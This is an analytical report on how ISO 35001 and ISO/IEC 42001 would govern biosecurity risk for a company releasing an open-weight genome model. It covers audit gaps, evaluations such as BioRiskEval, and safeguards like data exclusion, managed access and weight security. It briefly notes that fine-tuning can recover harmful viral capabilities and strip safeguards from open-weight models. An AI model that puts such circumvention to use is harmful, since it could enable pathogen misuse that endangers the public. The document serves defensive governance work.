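Clause 6 requires the organisation to design its processes, and clause 8 requires it to carry them out. Clause 8.2, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires a risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur. The organisation chooses the intervals. A new version of the genome model would clearly be a significant change. It is less clear whether the organisation must reassess after a change outside its control, such as a stranger publishing a method for removing the model's safeguards. The clause does not limit "changes" to those the organisation makes, so a careful developer would reassess in that case too.

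Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to carry out its treatment plan and verify that it works. If an assessment reveals a new risk that needs treatment, the organisation repeats the process in clause 6.1.3. If a treatment is ineffective, it has to review the treatment and update the plan. The company might discover that its model can still write plausible sequences for human viruses it never trained on, because it learned enough from related animal viruses. It could not then leave its statement of applicability unchanged and keep relying on data removal.

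Under clause 9, the organisation decides what it needs to monitor and measure, how and when. Davies points out this freedom in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article for privacy professionals, and calls the standard "light on detail". The company could measure the number of reported misuse attempts, the results of virologists' tests or just the percentage of staff who had completed their training. The last is the easiest to collect and has the least to do with biological harm.

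The organisation must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals to check whether its system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 and to its own requirements. It must choose auditors who will be objective and impartial. In a company of 40 people, the few who understand both genome models and virology have probably worked on the assessment, and they shouldn't audit their own work. ISO/IEC allows the company to hire an outside party to conduct the internal audit, which would solve the problem at some expense.

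Top management then reviews the system. The required inputs include audit results, monitoring results, trends in nonconformities and changes in the organisation's circumstances. The latest risk assessment isn't required. Managers would probably see it anyway, but a review could cover every required input and spend very little time on what the model might do.

Clause 10 covers nonconformities. Suppose the company's procedure calls for two biologists to review each model before release, and only one reviewed the March model. The company must correct the failure, deal with its consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. It must then review whether the correction worked.

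Suppose both biologists reviewed the model and everyone followed the procedure, but a stranger later used the model to design a toxin. The company may still have fulfilled every requirement, in which case it would have no nonconformity to correct, even if the toxin caused serious harm. Clause 8.3 would still oblige the company to review its risk treatment once it learned of the toxin, because the toxin would be evidence that the treatment had failed. ISO 35001 addresses incidents more directly. Its clause 10.2 is titled "Incident, nonconformity, and corrective action", while the corresponding title in ISO/IEC 42001 omits "incident".

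### The guidance in ISO/IEC 23894

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a risk process but gives little advice on running one. A note refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, for that advice. ISO/IEC 23894 came out in February 2023, ten months before ISO/IEC 42001.

The guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 (2018), ISO's general guidelines on managing risk of any kind. ISO/IEC kept the clause order and added text where AI seemed to need it, but in many places it added nothing. Of the eight principles taken from ISO 31000, three have only a note that there is no specific guidance for AI. Much of the text just refers the reader to the corresponding clause of ISO 31000, so a company needs both documents to use the guidance properly.

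The process in clause 6 has six parts, most of which have a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001:

- communication and consultation with the people affected
- defining the scope, context and risk criteria (compare clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001)
- risk assessment, which consists of identification, analysis and evaluation (6.1.2)
- risk treatment, from choosing options to carrying out a plan (6.1.3)
- monitoring and review (clauses 8 and 9)
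- recording and reporting.

Some of the added advice would help the developer of a biological design model. ISO/IEC recommends dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, and warns that an AI system may affect more people than the organisation first expected. It advises considering domain-specific guidelines on AI, which for this developer would include any on biosecurity. It also recommends paying particular attention to risk at the project level, where staff know the system best.

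The advice on information is less helpful to a company that publishes its weights. ISO/IEC advises developers to track further uses of their systems. It recognises that intellectual property, contracts or market conditions can limit this tracking, and recommends recording such limits in the risk process. These limits imply some kind of customer relationship. The company could record that it cannot know who runs its model, but the guidance offers no substitute for that information.

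Three annexes follow. Annex A describes common objectives and Annex B common sources of risk. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, lists the 11 objectives and seven sources. The objectives include safety, security, privacy, fairness and robustness. The sources are:

- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- level of automation
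- machine learning, including the quality of data
- hardware
- the system's life cycle
- technology readiness.

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 repeats both lists under the same headings. Most of the risk sources are ways an AI system can fail or surprise its operators. Misuse of a system that works as intended has no heading of its own, although it is the main concern about a genome model that designs viruses well. A developer could place misuse under the system's life cycle, and ISO/IEC 42001 states that its list is not exhaustive. But a company that used the seven headings as a checklist could complete it without considering malicious users.

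The OECD, which keeps a catalogue of AI policies, says the third annex of ISO/IEC 23894 gives an example of how the steps of risk management fit into an AI system's life cycle. The stages that matter most for the company are those before it publishes the weights.

ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so no organisation can be certified to it. Its recommendations are worded with "should", and its scope allows any organisation to customise them. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 only in notes and an informative annex, so it does not turn these recommendations into requirements. Its one normative reference is to a vocabulary of AI terms.

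Standards retailers in Ireland and Singapore list the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC's guidance as current. Their listings show only which edition is on sale, so a committee could still have begun work on a new one. CEN adopted the 2023 text as a European standard in February 2024.

### The two standards clause by clause

The table below compares the requirements of ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The entries for ISO 35001 follow its published introduction and clause titles.

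| Clause | In both | Only in ISO 35001 | Only in ISO/IEC 42001 | Fixed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Circumstances, interested parties, scope of the system | Nothing beyond its subject, biorisk | Purpose of the AI systems and the organisation's role | Which models or teams the system must include |
| 5. Leadership | Commitment, policy, assigned responsibilities | Five named roles, including a biorisk management committee and advisor | An AI policy that provides a framework for AI objectives | Who can stop the release of a model |
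| 6. Planning | Objectives, and risk assessment against the organisation's own criteria | A separate step for identifying hazards and threats | Comparison with Annex A, statement of applicability, impact assessment | The limit of acceptable risk and any test of a model's biological capabilities |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence, awareness, communication, documents | Worker health, personnel reliability, information security, suppliers | Nothing major in the clause (Annex A has controls on data, tools and suppliers) | What an assessor of biological models must know |
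| 8. Operation | Planning and control of operations | Materials inventory, protective equipment, decontamination, emergencies, transport | Repeated risk and impact assessments, carrying out the treatment plan | How often to reassess a model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | No additional headings | No additional headings | Which results to measure and what counts as good enough |
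| 10. Improvement | Corrective action, continual improvement | Incidents, alongside nonconformities | No additional headings | How to correct a model that others have already copied |

The two standards differ most in clauses 5 and 8. In ISO 35001, these clauses require specific biosafety roles and laboratory operations. A laboratory that keeps dangerous cultures would have great difficulty justifying the absence of an inventory. ISO/IEC 42001 puts most of its AI-specific material in Annex A, and a developer can exclude an Annex A control and still conform if it gives a reason that agrees with its risk assessment.

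This difference partly reflects the range of organisations each committee had in mind. Most laboratories that handle hazardous materials need decontamination and protective equipment. The users of ISO/IEC 42001 might include a bank that screens loan applications, a hospital that reads scans and the company with its genome model, and few detailed safeguards would suit all of them.

ISO/IEC addresses the lack of detail by combining standards. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 describes integration with other management-system standards, generic or sector-specific, as essential for developing AI responsibly. Its examples include ISO 22000 for food safety and ISO 13485 for medical devices. A maker of diagnostic software can take its AI controls from ISO/IEC 42001 and its medical requirements from ISO 13485, which was written for such companies.

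ISO 35001 would be the obvious standard to combine with ISO/IEC 42001 for a biological design model, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention it in Annex D or in the bibliography. A developer with its own laboratory could still combine the two, since their clauses follow the same order, but a combined risk register would need to distinguish two meanings of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 a risk can be good or bad and can concern something as ordinary as a late release, while biorisk in ISO 35001 always involves biological material as a source of harm.

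The 40-person company can certify its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but it cannot properly combine this with a sector standard, as Annex D recommends, because ISO 35001, which would supply the biological content, does not apply to a company with no biological materials. The company could still add ISO 35001's separate step for identifying hazards and threats to its own risk process. An internal auditor would then have to check that the company followed this step, because clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's.

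## Would either standard make a developer find its model's biological hazards?

A developer can treat only the risks it has identified, and the two standards have it identify them differently. Under ISO 35001, the developer starts from the things and people that could cause harm, while under ISO/IEC 42001 it starts from what it wants to achieve and separately assesses the effects on other people.

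### Two starting points

Under ISO 35001, the laboratory that wants to study resistant *Salmonella* starts by considering the organism, the planned work, the building and anyone who might want to take the culture. It doesn't need to set an objective first.

The 40-person company could adapt the same questions to its model, asking what the model can do, what a user would have to do to cause harm with its output, and who will have access to it. But ISO 35001 doesn't require a company with no biological materials to ask them.

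ISO/IEC 42001 does apply to the company, but it ties the risk assessment to the company's own objectives. The standard's introduction also makes a narrow list of risks easier to defend. There, ISO/IEC (2023) expects organisations to concentrate on features "unique to AI", such as continuous learning or a lack of explainability. A genome model that designs viruses well is dangerous because of what it has learned about viruses, and it would be no safer if it could explain every design. The introduction sets no requirements, but a developer could still quote it to an auditor.

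The note to clause 6.1.1 would let a company define risk in terms of harm by borrowing another sector's definition. Its example comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to including safety in standards, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. That definition excludes a missed release date but covers an altered pathogen, whatever the company's objectives are. However, the company has to choose this definition, and even if it does, clause 6.1.2 still refers to objectives.

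### The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to the question in ISO 35001. It requires the developer to define a process for assessing what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. Each assessment must determine the potential consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse", taking into account the technical and societal context of deployment and the applicable jurisdictions. The developer must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

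These duties don't depend on the developer's objectives. If misuse is foreseeable, the developer must assess its consequences for the public, even if its only objectives are accuracy and a June release.

None of the 26 definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 covers misuse, so the developer has to decide which misuse is foreseeable. The developer can also "consider" a result without acting on it. A note says that an organisation can require a specialised assessment of safety, privacy or security in some contexts. A biosecurity assessment would fit there, but the note doesn't make one mandatory.

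Guidance on how to do the assessment came 17 months later, when ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42005. Its clause 5 sets out the process in this order:

1. Document the process and fit it into the organisation's other management processes.
2. Decide when to assess a system and how much the assessment should cover.
3. Allocate responsibilities.
4. Establish thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts.
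5. Perform the assessment and analyse the results.
6. Record, report and approve them.
7. Monitor and review.

The record described in Clause 6 covers the system's capabilities, purpose, and intended and unintended uses, along with the data, the algorithms and models, the deployment environment and the people affected. It also covers benefits, harms, failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and measures to address the harms and benefits.

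The 40-person company could use this well. If its model proposes viral sequences, the company would have to say so under capabilities. In step 4 it could classify the design of viruses that infect humans as a restricted use and send anything in that class to outside virologists. The heading on geographical area is less useful, because anyone in any country can download published weights.

A company that answered every heading honestly would find it hard to avoid discussing pathogens. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and a developer can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without reading it. Its introduction mentions unfair or discriminatory outcomes, environmental harm and job losses, but no biological concerns. Staff who take their examples from that page will probably write an assessment that suits a recruitment tool better than a biological design model.

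### What a competent search involves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, concentrates its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experiment planning. It mostly sets aside tools for benign classification, interpretation or quality control. The company's model proposes sequences, so it is a design tool.

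The company then has to name the capabilities that could cause harm. RAND, a research organisation, has a scoring tool that covers changes to a pathogen's host range (the species it can infect), evasion of the immune system and increased transmission. According to *BioTIER*, the tool combines these factors with an assessment of what a given actor can do. This is very close to ISO 35001's combination of hazards and threats. The actor matters because a model might save a trained virologist some months but be useless to someone who has never grown a virus.

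Evaluations show whether a particular model has these capabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that developers test before release whether the model generates hazardous sequences, whether it predicts virulence, whether its designs evade screening, and how it performs after further training for harmful purposes. For open-weight models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a framework that measures how well a model handles sequences from harmful domains and how well it predicts mutation effects and virulence. The same paper found that fine-tuning and probing may recover harmful capabilities despite data filtering, so testing only the developer's own version could miss part of the hazard.

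A test score can mislead too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that simple features such as sequence length or the proportions of the four DNA letters can be enough to solve some benchmark tasks. For example, if the task is to pick out viruses that infect humans, and those viruses have the longest genomes in the test set, a program that only counted letters would score very well. Scores can also be too high because the test items resemble the training data. A developer should therefore check whether performance collapses once it controls for the shortcuts. An auditor who sees only one score in a report can't tell whether the developer did this check.

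### Predictions and working organisms

A sequence that a model rates as likely may do nothing in a cell. Ouyang and Dong (2026), in *ViroBench*, tested genome models on viral tasks in 18 scenarios and found that the statistical likelihood of generated sequences did not reliably track their biological function. *From prompts to genomes* gives some of the reasons. A viral genome has to replicate, fit inside its shell and suit its host, and a model can generate statistically likely DNA that fails at any of these. The further a design departs from known viruses, the less anyone can infer by comparing it with them.

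The laboratory evidence so far comes from bacteriophages. ScienceBlog, a science news site, reports that 16 AI-designed bacteriophages, about 5.6% of the designs (roughly one in 18), replicated and suppressed their target bacteria. Someone with a laboratory who is willing to test many designs can work with that success rate, even though a developer could cite the failures as proof that its model only makes predictions. The rate could be very different for viruses that infect humans.

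The company also cannot settle the matter by experiment. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the developers of Evo 2, the large genome model, regard experimental validation as a major challenge, because making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. Dangerous designs pose a worse problem, because a laboratory that built one to test it would have created the hazard. Developers therefore have to rely on computational tests, harmless substitutes and expert judgement.

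Experts can review a sample of outputs, or act as a "red team" that tries to get harmful ones. They should also look at how people will run the model. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) argues that the risk changes fundamentally when somebody connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan and reason, or builds it into an automated system that repeats and improves designs. A model that is hard to use today may become easier to misuse without any change to its weights.

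### A survey of 57 tools

The Global Risk Index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, is the most systematic attempt so far to apply one method to many biological tools. Zakaria describes six steps. The analysts defined categories of tool, searched for examples, shortlisted them, mapped the field, assessed each shortlisted tool and calculated a composite score. The eight categories were:

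- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- prediction of interactions between hosts and pathogens
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation.

The company's model belongs in the genome design category, but it also scores sequences, so some users might use it to predict pathogen properties. A developer that assessed it only as a design tool would miss that use.

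The search found 1,131 tools, and the analysts assessed 57 of them in detail, rating each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. (This is probably the survey that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites with a slightly lower total.) RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

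These ratings are for deciding which tools to examine more closely. The 57 tools were the most advanced of the 1,131, so the proportion of Red ratings across the full set could be much lower. Still, the index shows that outsiders can define categories in advance, apply them to very different models and distinguish one from another. An auditor could use a similar index to judge whether a developer had considered the right hazards.

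At present that would be difficult. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed, so a developer can't look up how a similar model fared. RAND plans a calculator that would assess a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters, but says it will not function as a safety certificate.

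### How developers have assessed their own models

Some developers publish short assessments of their own models. *Protein Set Transformer* describes an academic model trained on viral genomes, which its developers judged to pose a low biosecurity risk. They explain that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and 1% infect mammals, the most likely source of viruses that could spread to people. Of the viruses that infect humans, four are on a US list of bioterrorism agents, and a US surveillance programme tracks ten more. The developers didn't train the model to consider which host a virus infects, so they expect these few viruses to have had little influence on it. They add that the model's finest level of detail is the whole protein.

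This is a better assessment than many developers provide. It names the harm and gives figures that another virologist could check. But its conclusions about the model's abilities are based on the training data, and a model might still learn a good deal from a small share of that data. Ouyang and Dong found that training on a wide variety of organisms improved performance on viral tasks more than using a larger model did, so related animal viruses might make up for the scarce human ones. They studied models of DNA or RNA sequences, so their result may not apply to a protein model. A direct test would be more convincing than either argument.

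*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* gives a different reason for reassurance. The model's training data include human pathogens, but its developers argue that it poses substantially less risk than a generative model because it produces numerical summaries of sequences for later analysis instead of writing new ones. That argument is fair for generation but less reassuring for prediction, which accounts for two of the three abilities that BioRiskEval measures. The 40-person company couldn't use the argument because its model writes sequences.

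Evo 2's developers went further and tested their model. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says they left pathogens of humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. ScienceBlog reports that they then checked the effect and found that, on some tasks, the model did no better than chance with viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). They also tried to make it produce proteins from pathogenic viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says evaluators should also allow for what a model might gain from additional data, which is especially relevant to models with open weights.

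### Three registers for one company

The 40-person company now has to write its own list of hazards. Suppose it uses ISO 35001's method, although the standard doesn't apply to the company, and treats the model as the source of harm.

| Hazard or threat | How harm could follow | How the company would check |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes functional sequences for viruses that infect humans | Someone builds a design, on purpose or without realising what it does | Generation tests that virologists review |
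| The model predicts which mutations affect host range, immune evasion or transmission | Someone uses the predictions to alter a pathogen | Comparison with existing laboratory data |
| The model's designs evade DNA suppliers' screening | A supplier ships something it would have refused | Tests with a screening provider |
| People with harmful intent and laboratory skills obtain the weights | They run the model in private, perhaps after further training | Assessment of what they could do without the model |

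Under ISO/IEC 42001, a conscientious version would begin with the company's three objectives and add the result of the impact assessment.

| Starting point | Risk | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: predict mutations more accurately than the last model | Accuracy is poor for species with little training data | Researchers |
| Objective: publish by June | A dispute over data licences delays the release | The company |
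| Objective: attract 5,000 research users | Users mistake a score for a laboratory result | Researchers, and possibly patients |
| Impact assessment: foreseeable misuse | A stranger uses the model to alter a pathogen | The public |

Both registers include misuse, but the ISO/IEC 42001 register covers it in a single line that doesn't specify which capability to test. The company could split that line into the more specific hazards in the ISO 35001 register, but ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't require it to.

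A less careful company might write this:

| Risk | Description |
|---|---|
| Bias | The training data over-represent some human populations |
| Privacy | The model might reproduce part of an identifiable person's genome |
| Reliability | The model gives confident scores to sequences unlike any it has seen |

All of these are real problems, and a team that worked from general AI guidance could easily stop there.

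### Could an auditor reject the thin register?

A risk register that lists no biological hazards would fail immediately if ISO 35001 applied. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor would have to identify a requirement that the register breaches before failing it.

Clause 6.1.2 is little help if the company's objectives don't mention safety. If the auditor cites the system's domain under clause 6.1.1, the company could reply that two of its three entries are about human genomes and the other is about biological sequences. Clause 6.1.1 also requires the company to reduce undesired effects but doesn't specify which ones, so the auditor and the company could argue about that for a long time.

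Clause 6.1.4 is much easier to audit. Without knowing any biology, the auditor can ask for the impact assessment and check whether it covers foreseeable misuse. If it doesn't, the company has failed to meet a requirement.

The company might have covered misuse with only a mild example, such as a clinic using the research model to diagnose patients. The auditor would then have to show that pathogen design is also foreseeable. That shouldn't be hard in 2026, because Arc Institute excluded human pathogens from Evo 2's data over safety concerns, and Zimmer (2026), reporting on AI-designed viruses in the *New York Times*, raised the possibility of someone using the technology to invent dangerous pathogens.

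Now suppose the company adds a line to its assessment and its register saying "Use of the model to design pathogens: unlikely, because users would need a laboratory." With the hazard listed, the auditor can no longer rely much on clause 6.1.4. The auditor can still object that a one-sentence opinion with no method can't give the valid results that clause 6.1.2 calls for. But the company could answer by running one weak benchmark, and an auditor who knows little biology would probably accept the score. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has much less power to make a developer investigate the hazard than to make it record the hazard.

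### The reply from competence and interested parties

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 would say that this reads clause 6 in isolation. The company must also consider its interested parties, including the public, under clause 4.2 and have competent staff under clause 7.2. A competent virologist who took the public's interests seriously would not sign the thin register.

The argument from interested parties is stronger than it first seems. ISO/IEC's definition of a requirement includes needs and expectations that are "generally implied", meaning customary or common practice. If genome-model developers customarily assessed biosecurity hazards, the public could expect this company to do the same, even if no contract or law required it. Some prominent developers do take precautions. *Protein Set Transformer* mentions that the AlphaFold 3 web server refuses predictions for certain viral proteins, and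 that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, kept viral sequences and those of agents listed as dangerous out of its training data. But very few of the tools in the survey cited earlier had any safeguards. Assessing a hazard takes less work than building a safeguard, so assessment may be more common, though it would be hard to prove this to a company that disagreed. The company also chooses which of these requirements its management system will address.

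The competence clause has a circular weakness. A company will naturally decide what competence its staff need by looking at the risks it has already identified. If its risk register lists bias, privacy and reliability, it will conclude that it needs a statistician, a lawyer and engineers, and it can show the auditor that it has them. Without a virologist, however, it is less likely to notice that biological hazards are missing from the register.

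The reply is therefore strongest where the auditor already suspects a gap. That auditor can ask who decided that pathogen design was unlikely and what that person knows about viruses. A funder could ask the same questions and request the impact assessment, but under clause 6.1.4 the company decides whether to share the result and with whom.

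## Which safeguards would either standard require before a model is released?

The 40-person company has listed misuse of its genome model as a risk and decided to reduce that risk. It now has to choose safeguards, most of them before it publishes the weights. ISO 35001 comes with a recommended order for choosing measures, written for laboratories. ISO/IEC 42001 has a list of controls from which each developer chooses.

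### The order of controls

CEN's *CWA 15793* (2011) recommends a hierarchy of measures, from eliminating the work down to personal protective equipment. ABSA International describes much the same order in ISO's 2026 guidance.

Measures early in the order keep working when people make mistakes. If the hospital laboratory replaces its resistant *Salmonella* with a harmless strain, a torn glove hardly matters. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of which involved procedural errors by staff.

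Most of the order has a counterpart for a model:

- Elimination would mean not training the model, or not releasing it.
- For substitution, the company could train on viruses that infect only bacteria, or publish a model that scores sequences but can't write them.
- Isolation would mean keeping the weights on the company's own servers and letting users send in requests.
- An engineering control would be software that screens those requests and the model's answers.
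- Administrative rules would include a licence that forbids harmful use.

Protective equipment has no real counterpart for a genome model, because it protects the person doing the work, and the people most at risk from a misused model are strangers to its user.

Publishing the weights removes the controls in the middle of this list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that biological models can't recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model. A user who runs the model at home can leave out the screening software. The company then has only elimination and substitution, which it must complete before release, and a licence that a malicious user will ignore.

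CEN only recommends this order, and ISO 35001 gives little guidance on how effective different measures are, according to *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices*. An auditor could ask a laboratory why it relied on gloves when a safer strain was available, but would have to base any objection on the laboratory's own risk assessment.

### From the freezer to the server

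CEN recommends that only authorised people with a demonstrable need have access to the biological agents in a laboratory's inventory. The inventory should name the person responsible for each material and show what the laboratory has used up or destroyed. The company could keep the same kind of record for its model's weights, listing every copy, who holds it and why. An inventory check could reveal a stolen vial but not a copied file, because the original file stays in place, so the company would also need logs of who had opened or moved the file.

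Staff vetting carries over to a model developer almost unchanged. CEN requires a policy on personnel reliability and lets the checks vary with the risk, from employment references to criminal records and finances. It also requires measures to exclude people where necessary, and recommends that these cover access to computer records as well as the building. A developer can vet the engineers who are able to copy the weights and cancel their accounts when they leave, but it can't do this for members of the public who download the model.

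*Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* (Danelyan and Tumanyan, 2025) describes a certified veterinary laboratory where staff need a keycard to enter the secure corridors and a fingerprint to open the store of dangerous pathogens. An electronic system tracks the pathogens, and each user's login gives access only to the information their role requires. A developer could protect its offices, servers and model files in similar layers.

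The same laboratory also shows why controls should be based on a risk assessment. Before certification, consultants found that it had police guards, cameras and alarms but had never assessed its biorisks. A developer could make the same mistake by spending heavily on encryption for a model that it planned to make freely available.

Transport rules suit a model that goes to known recipients. CEN recommends using a reliable carrier, having a responsible manager sign transfer forms, and keeping records that make each movement traceable. The company could follow similar rules if it sent its weights to a few university groups under contract. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a 2014 case in which a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a mild influenza strain with the highly pathogenic H5N1 and sent the culture to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, which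 discovered the contamination. The failure was serious, but the culture had a known recipient that could secure or destroy it. The company would have no list of recipients if it released its weights for public download.

Decontamination has no workable counterpart after publication. A laboratory can kill a culture, but the company can delete only its own copies.

Incident response has a partial equivalent for a model developer. CEN requires an organisation to identify credible emergency scenarios and recommends recording why it dismissed any others. The company could plan for theft of the weights, or for a report that the model can do something its own tests missed. It could suspend a hosted model within minutes. If the weights were already public, it could warn the authorities and the companies that make DNA, but people would still have copies.

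Two of CEN's less prominent requirements would be useful before a release. An organisation must set criteria for which work needs prior approval, and a developer could adapt these to decide which models need the biorisk committee's consent. The organisation's policy must also commit it to putting biorisk management ahead of operational needs unrelated to health and safety. This company would therefore have to put the virologists' review ahead of the June deadline. Both requirements would need rewriting for a model, since CEN wrote them for facilities that hold biological agents.

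### What Annex A offers before a release

Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, lists the headings for all 38 controls. The six groups most relevant to a release contain 28 of them.

The first of these groups, A.5, has four controls on impact assessment, which cover the process, its documentation, effects on individuals or groups, and effects on society. A developer would gain little by excluding them, because clause 6.1.4 separately requires an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse.

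The nine life-cycle controls in A.6 cover a system from its design objectives to its operation. One requires verification and validation, which broadly means checking that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. If the company specifies only that the model should predict mutations accurately, an accuracy test may be enough. If it also specifies that the model must not write functional sequences for viruses that infect humans, it has to test for that too. Conditions such as approval by outside virologists would fit naturally under the deployment control, but the company decides whether to include them.

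A.6 also has controls on monitoring and event logs. A company that hosts its model could record each request and look for users who repeatedly asked for dangerous designs. If it published the weights instead, any logs would be on other people's computers.

The data controls in A.7 cover acquisition, quality, provenance (where the data came from) and preparation. Good provenance records would let an auditor check a company's claim that it had left human viruses out of its training data, but a company that had trained on thousands of human viral genomes could keep equally good records and would also satisfy the control.

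A.8 covers information for users and other interested parties. For a company that publishes its weights, the external reporting control is probably the most useful of these. It could give a scientist who discovered a dangerous capability a place to send the evidence, and the company might not otherwise learn of the capability.

In ISO/IEC 42001, the A.9 controls cover use, including intended use, and the A.10 controls cover responsibilities, suppliers and customers. A company that hosts its model could limit it to named research projects and write that limit into each customer's contract. It could put the same limit in the licence of an open-weight model, but it would rarely know when someone had broken the licence.

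None of the 38 headings mentions model weights, access to a model or security. Security appears only among the optional objectives in Annex C. A developer that wanted firmer requirements for protecting its weights could use ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard. Garbuglia and colleagues suggest that this standard may be relevant to laboratories with sensitive pathogen inventories, and the same reasoning applies to a company with sensitive weights.

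### What the developer may leave out

A developer can exclude any Annex A control if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability. A company that gives its model away might exclude event logs because it won't operate the model after publishing it, and the control on customers because it has none. Both reasons would be true, but they would be much harder to defend if the company sold access to a hosted model. Publishing the model therefore makes it easier to justify excluding controls, even though it leaves the company with less control over the model.

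The company must determine all the controls it needs to carry out its chosen risk treatment. If its own criteria class misuse as unacceptable but its statement of applicability contains nothing that would reduce misuse, the two are inconsistent and the auditor can record a nonconformity.

This argument can force the company to adopt some safeguard, but not a particular one. The company could add a licence that forbids harmful use, rate the likelihood of misuse one point lower and report that the risk now met the company's risk criteria. A sceptical auditor could ask for evidence that licences deter people who want to make pathogens. Nothing in Annex A would let the auditor insist on removing viral data or restricting access instead, unless a law or contract already required it. Whether managers may accept the remaining risk is a separate decision.

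### Four safeguards in use

*Excluding data from training* takes effect before anyone else has the model. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open both excluded viral data, and Evo 2's poor results on some tasks with eukaryotic viruses suggest that exclusion can weaken a capability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* suggests that it may not be a robust safeguard by itself. Exclusion also makes the model less useful to people who study the same viruses in order to treat them.

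*Managed access* means giving different users different levels of access to a model. The options can range from releasing the weights openly, to limiting access to approved researchers, to hosting the model so that its weights never leave the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AlphaProteo, which is restricted, with ConoDL, a biological tool with open weights. The AlphaProteo example doesn't show how much misuse the restriction has prevented.

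A developer also has to decide which abilities to restrict. *ABC-Bench*, which tested AI agents, recommends reducing, for all users, the agents' ability to evade DNA suppliers' screening, while access to their ability to design DNA fragments and operate laboratory robots could be tiered. It also cites a proposal to keep especially dual-use capabilities out of widely available models but let accredited researchers use them after identity checks.

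*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how a developer might build such a system. It implements recommendations from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological risks. The software screens a proposed design in five ways and combines the results using a noisy-OR, in which a higher danger score on one check can never lower the total. In the standard form, two checks that each give a 50% probability of danger produce a combined probability of 75%, because 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The software then combines its verdict with the user's access tier, but no tier can unlock a design that the software has refused.

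Deciding who belongs in each tier is the difficult part. *BioFirewall* can be connected to a service that checks users' credentials, but its developers say that this connection point is not itself a working authority. They also acknowledge that monitoring a user's session isn't sufficient and that new ways of disguising a request remain a problem. A developer that adopted the software would still have to find someone able to verify users' identities, for example by confirming that a person who claims to be a vaccine researcher is one.

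*Securing weights* means preventing their theft or unauthorised copying. Restricting access to a model depends on this, since one stolen copy could end the restriction. There is little public evidence of how well developers of biological models do it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a related method for published weights, which alters them without changing the model's initial behaviour so that common forms of further training recover less of a restricted virological capability. The review claims only that such training becomes less effective, and notes that further training has already removed safeguards from other open-weight models.

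*Staged release* starts with a small group of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. It differs from managed access because the developer intends to widen access and might eventually publish the weights. It has little public record as a biosecurity measure for biological design models, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning.

| Safeguard | Nearest match in ISO 35001 | Nearest match in ISO/IEC 42001 | Use | Evidence of effect |
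|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding data from training | Elimination or substitution | Data controls (A.7) | Evo 2, ESM3-open | Weakened Evo 2 on some viral tasks, but may not be robust |
| Managed access | Isolation, inventory access, checks on recipients | Use and customer controls (A.9, A.10) | AlphaProteo | Limits who can use a model; effect on misuse unclear |
| Securing weights | Physical and information security, personnel reliability | No dedicated control; the developer can add one | Necessary for any restricted model | Little public evidence on theft; early results on resisting further training |
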